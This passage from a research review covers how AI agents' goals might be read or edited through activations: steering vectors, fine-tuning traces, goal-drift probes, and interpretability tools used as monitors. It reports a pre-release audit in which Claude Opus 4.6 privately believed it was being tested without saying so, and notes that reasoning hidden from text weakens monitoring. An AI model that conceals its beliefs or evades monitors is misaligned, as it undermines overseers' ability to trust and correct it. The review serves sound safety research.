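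The edits moved the letter G but left the instruction to reach G unchanged. So even a successful edit to one layer might have changed only a belief about where the target is, as may be true of the edits to the mouse's cheese channels. An experimenter could come closer to changing the goal by copying activations between two prompts that show the same grid but name different letters as the destination.

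A developer would have little practical use for this edit, because rewriting the prompt is easier. Editing the activations matters more for goals that an agent acquired in training and that don't appear in the prompt. The attraction to useless keys may be a small example. If researchers could find and remove the activity behind it, the agent should stop collecting keys it doesn't need but still fetch one when a door blocks its way. Arghal and colleagues did not look for this activity.

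Other work suggests that some effects of training are easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The researchers ran both versions of each model on the first few tokens of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, its answers resembled its fine-tuning data. For example, one model had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers alone. With the difference added, it mentioned a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

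The study covers 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that received these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Removing the difference also made the fine-tuned models worse on their training data, so the models were using that difference.

But these traces show what the training data was about, which may not be what an agent pursues. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, since mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. An agent that gradually acquires a goal over months of varied training might not leave such obvious traces.

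### Steering vectors after the maze

After steering the mouse with the cheese vector, Turner and others tried the same kind of subtraction on GPT-2 in 2023, and suspected that it could also adjust the goals a network pursues. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to make a vector that shifts the topic or sentiment of a model's text with little effect on unrelated tasks. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues instead averaged the differences over many pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers. The approach became popular because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which mainly examines why the vectors are unreliable.

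Changing a model's tone or topic is some way from changing what it pursues. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering, and the use of examples in a prompt, as two ways to change how strongly a model believes that a concept applies. In a simplified version, adding a vector with strength $\alpha$ raises the log odds of concept $c$ over its opposite $c'$ by a fixed multiple of $\alpha$:

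$$\log\frac{p_\alpha(c \mid x)}{p_\alpha(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p_0(c \mid x)}{p_0(c' \mid x)} + k\alpha$$

If a concept starts at a probability of 50%, a shift of 2 in its log-odds raises it to 88%. If it starts at 2%, the same shift raises it only to 13%. On this account, a vector for a trait such as ambition might change what kind of character the model believes it is writing, which is closer to a change in belief than to a new goal. A model that acts on its own text may behave the same way in either case, at least until the text contradicts the character.

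### The same vector in a chat and in an agent

Researchers usually choose the strength of a steering vector by testing it in short chats. An agent's context is quite different because it includes tool descriptions, a required format and a record of earlier steps. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested whether a strength chosen in chat has the same effect in an agent's context. Pinto tried many strengths in both settings on six models and fitted curves to the results. The midpoint of each curve is the strength at which the vector has half its full effect.

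The midpoint shifted clearly in four models, down in three and up in one. Gemma-3-12B reached half of the effect at 62% of the strength it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more than in chat. The increase in Llama is less certain, because a stricter version of the analysis could not rule out zero shift.

An earlier method divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at a single strength. Pinto found that this ratio depends heavily on the strength. For Qwen2.5-7B in one test, it fell from about 10 to 0.84 as the strength increased, so the agent could look far more responsive than the chat model or slightly less. Results at high strengths can also be misleading. Pinto set aside one model's large apparent shift because its output as an agent had broken down.

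In the three model families with measurements, the steering vector reached the last layer at a similar size in both settings, but the rest of the network responded differently. A developer who wanted to steer an agent would therefore have to test the whole range of strengths on that agent. However, these experiments used a simple setup with dummy tools and steered general behaviour, not the agent's choice of target.

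### Signs that an agent is losing its task

Agents may also drift from a goal during long tasks, without any edit. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as it became longer. These models are now old, so current agents may drift at different rates.

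*Goal-Drift Probes* looks for early signs of such trouble in the activations. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plays text-based household games. Linear probes identified its task with 83.4% accuracy, adjusted for how common each task was. Another probe predicted three steps in advance whether the agent would fail. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, it ranked the failing run as more likely to fail about 99% of the time.

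The prediction remained good when the researchers removed information about the step count from the activations. A probe might otherwise have relied on that count, since longer runs are more likely to fail. On runs the researchers generated separately, the figure fell to between 88% and 91%, still far better than chance. The method also worked on Llama-3-8B.

It is less clear that the probe detects the loss of a goal, since an agent that remembers its task but can't find the right cupboard will also fail. The directions for different kinds of failure were very similar, which suggests a general signal that things are going badly. One could test whether the agent had lost its task by applying the task-identity probe just before a failure and checking whether it starts to misidentify the task.

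The work also reads the agent's activity without changing it. If the agent fails because its task representation fades, restoring that representation's activity from an earlier step should help it recover. If restoring it does nothing, the fading may be only a symptom. A monitor can be useful in either case, because a developer can stop the agent or repeat the instruction without editing its internals.

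### Choosing where to edit

The grid-world results suggest that the place where a probe works best may be a poor place to edit. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) choose where to edit based on each component's effect on the answer. They take pairs of contrasting long answers, such as one in verse and one in prose, and measure how much each component of the network contributes to the difference. They then steer only the components that contribute most. The components they consider include attention heads, which move information from one token to another.

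They tested three behaviours in three language models. When they steered only a few attention heads, choosing the heads this way worked better than choosing those from which a probe could best read the behaviour. A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) similarly reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether editing it will steer the model.

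Neither result concerns an agent's target, but the same approach could help in the grid world. An experimenter could measure which attention heads carry the goal's position from the grid to the later tokens, then edit a small set of those heads across several layers. This edit would be much narrower than replacing the whole grid, and if it sent the agent to the new position, it would show more about how the model works. If no small set were enough, that would support Arghal and colleagues' view that the information is spread across layers.

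### How much of a large model researchers can explain

A full account of a model's mechanisms would show where to edit, but no such account exists for a large language model. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards one by dividing networks into understandable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proven difficult and that the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

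Part of Anthropic's reason is urgency, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor only the text may therefore miss more. Tools that translate activations into words have made better progress, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

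*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. The researchers train two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, so training favors informative descriptions. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions exposed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

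In principle, someone could also use the second copy to change the agent's activations, by editing a description of what the agent is about to do and converting the new text into an activation. But this would still replace activations at only one place, which was not enough in the grid world. A readable description of one activation also doesn't show how many other places hold the same information.

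Researchers at Goodfire are more optimistic about full accounts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual neurons in language models have few uses and that short descriptions can predict when they will fire. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this holds, researchers could more easily trace a goal's position from the prompt to the move, one neuron at a time. A goal that came from training would be harder to find, because an attraction to keys, for example, could depend on thousands of neurons, each with a sensible description that doesn't refer to wanting keys.
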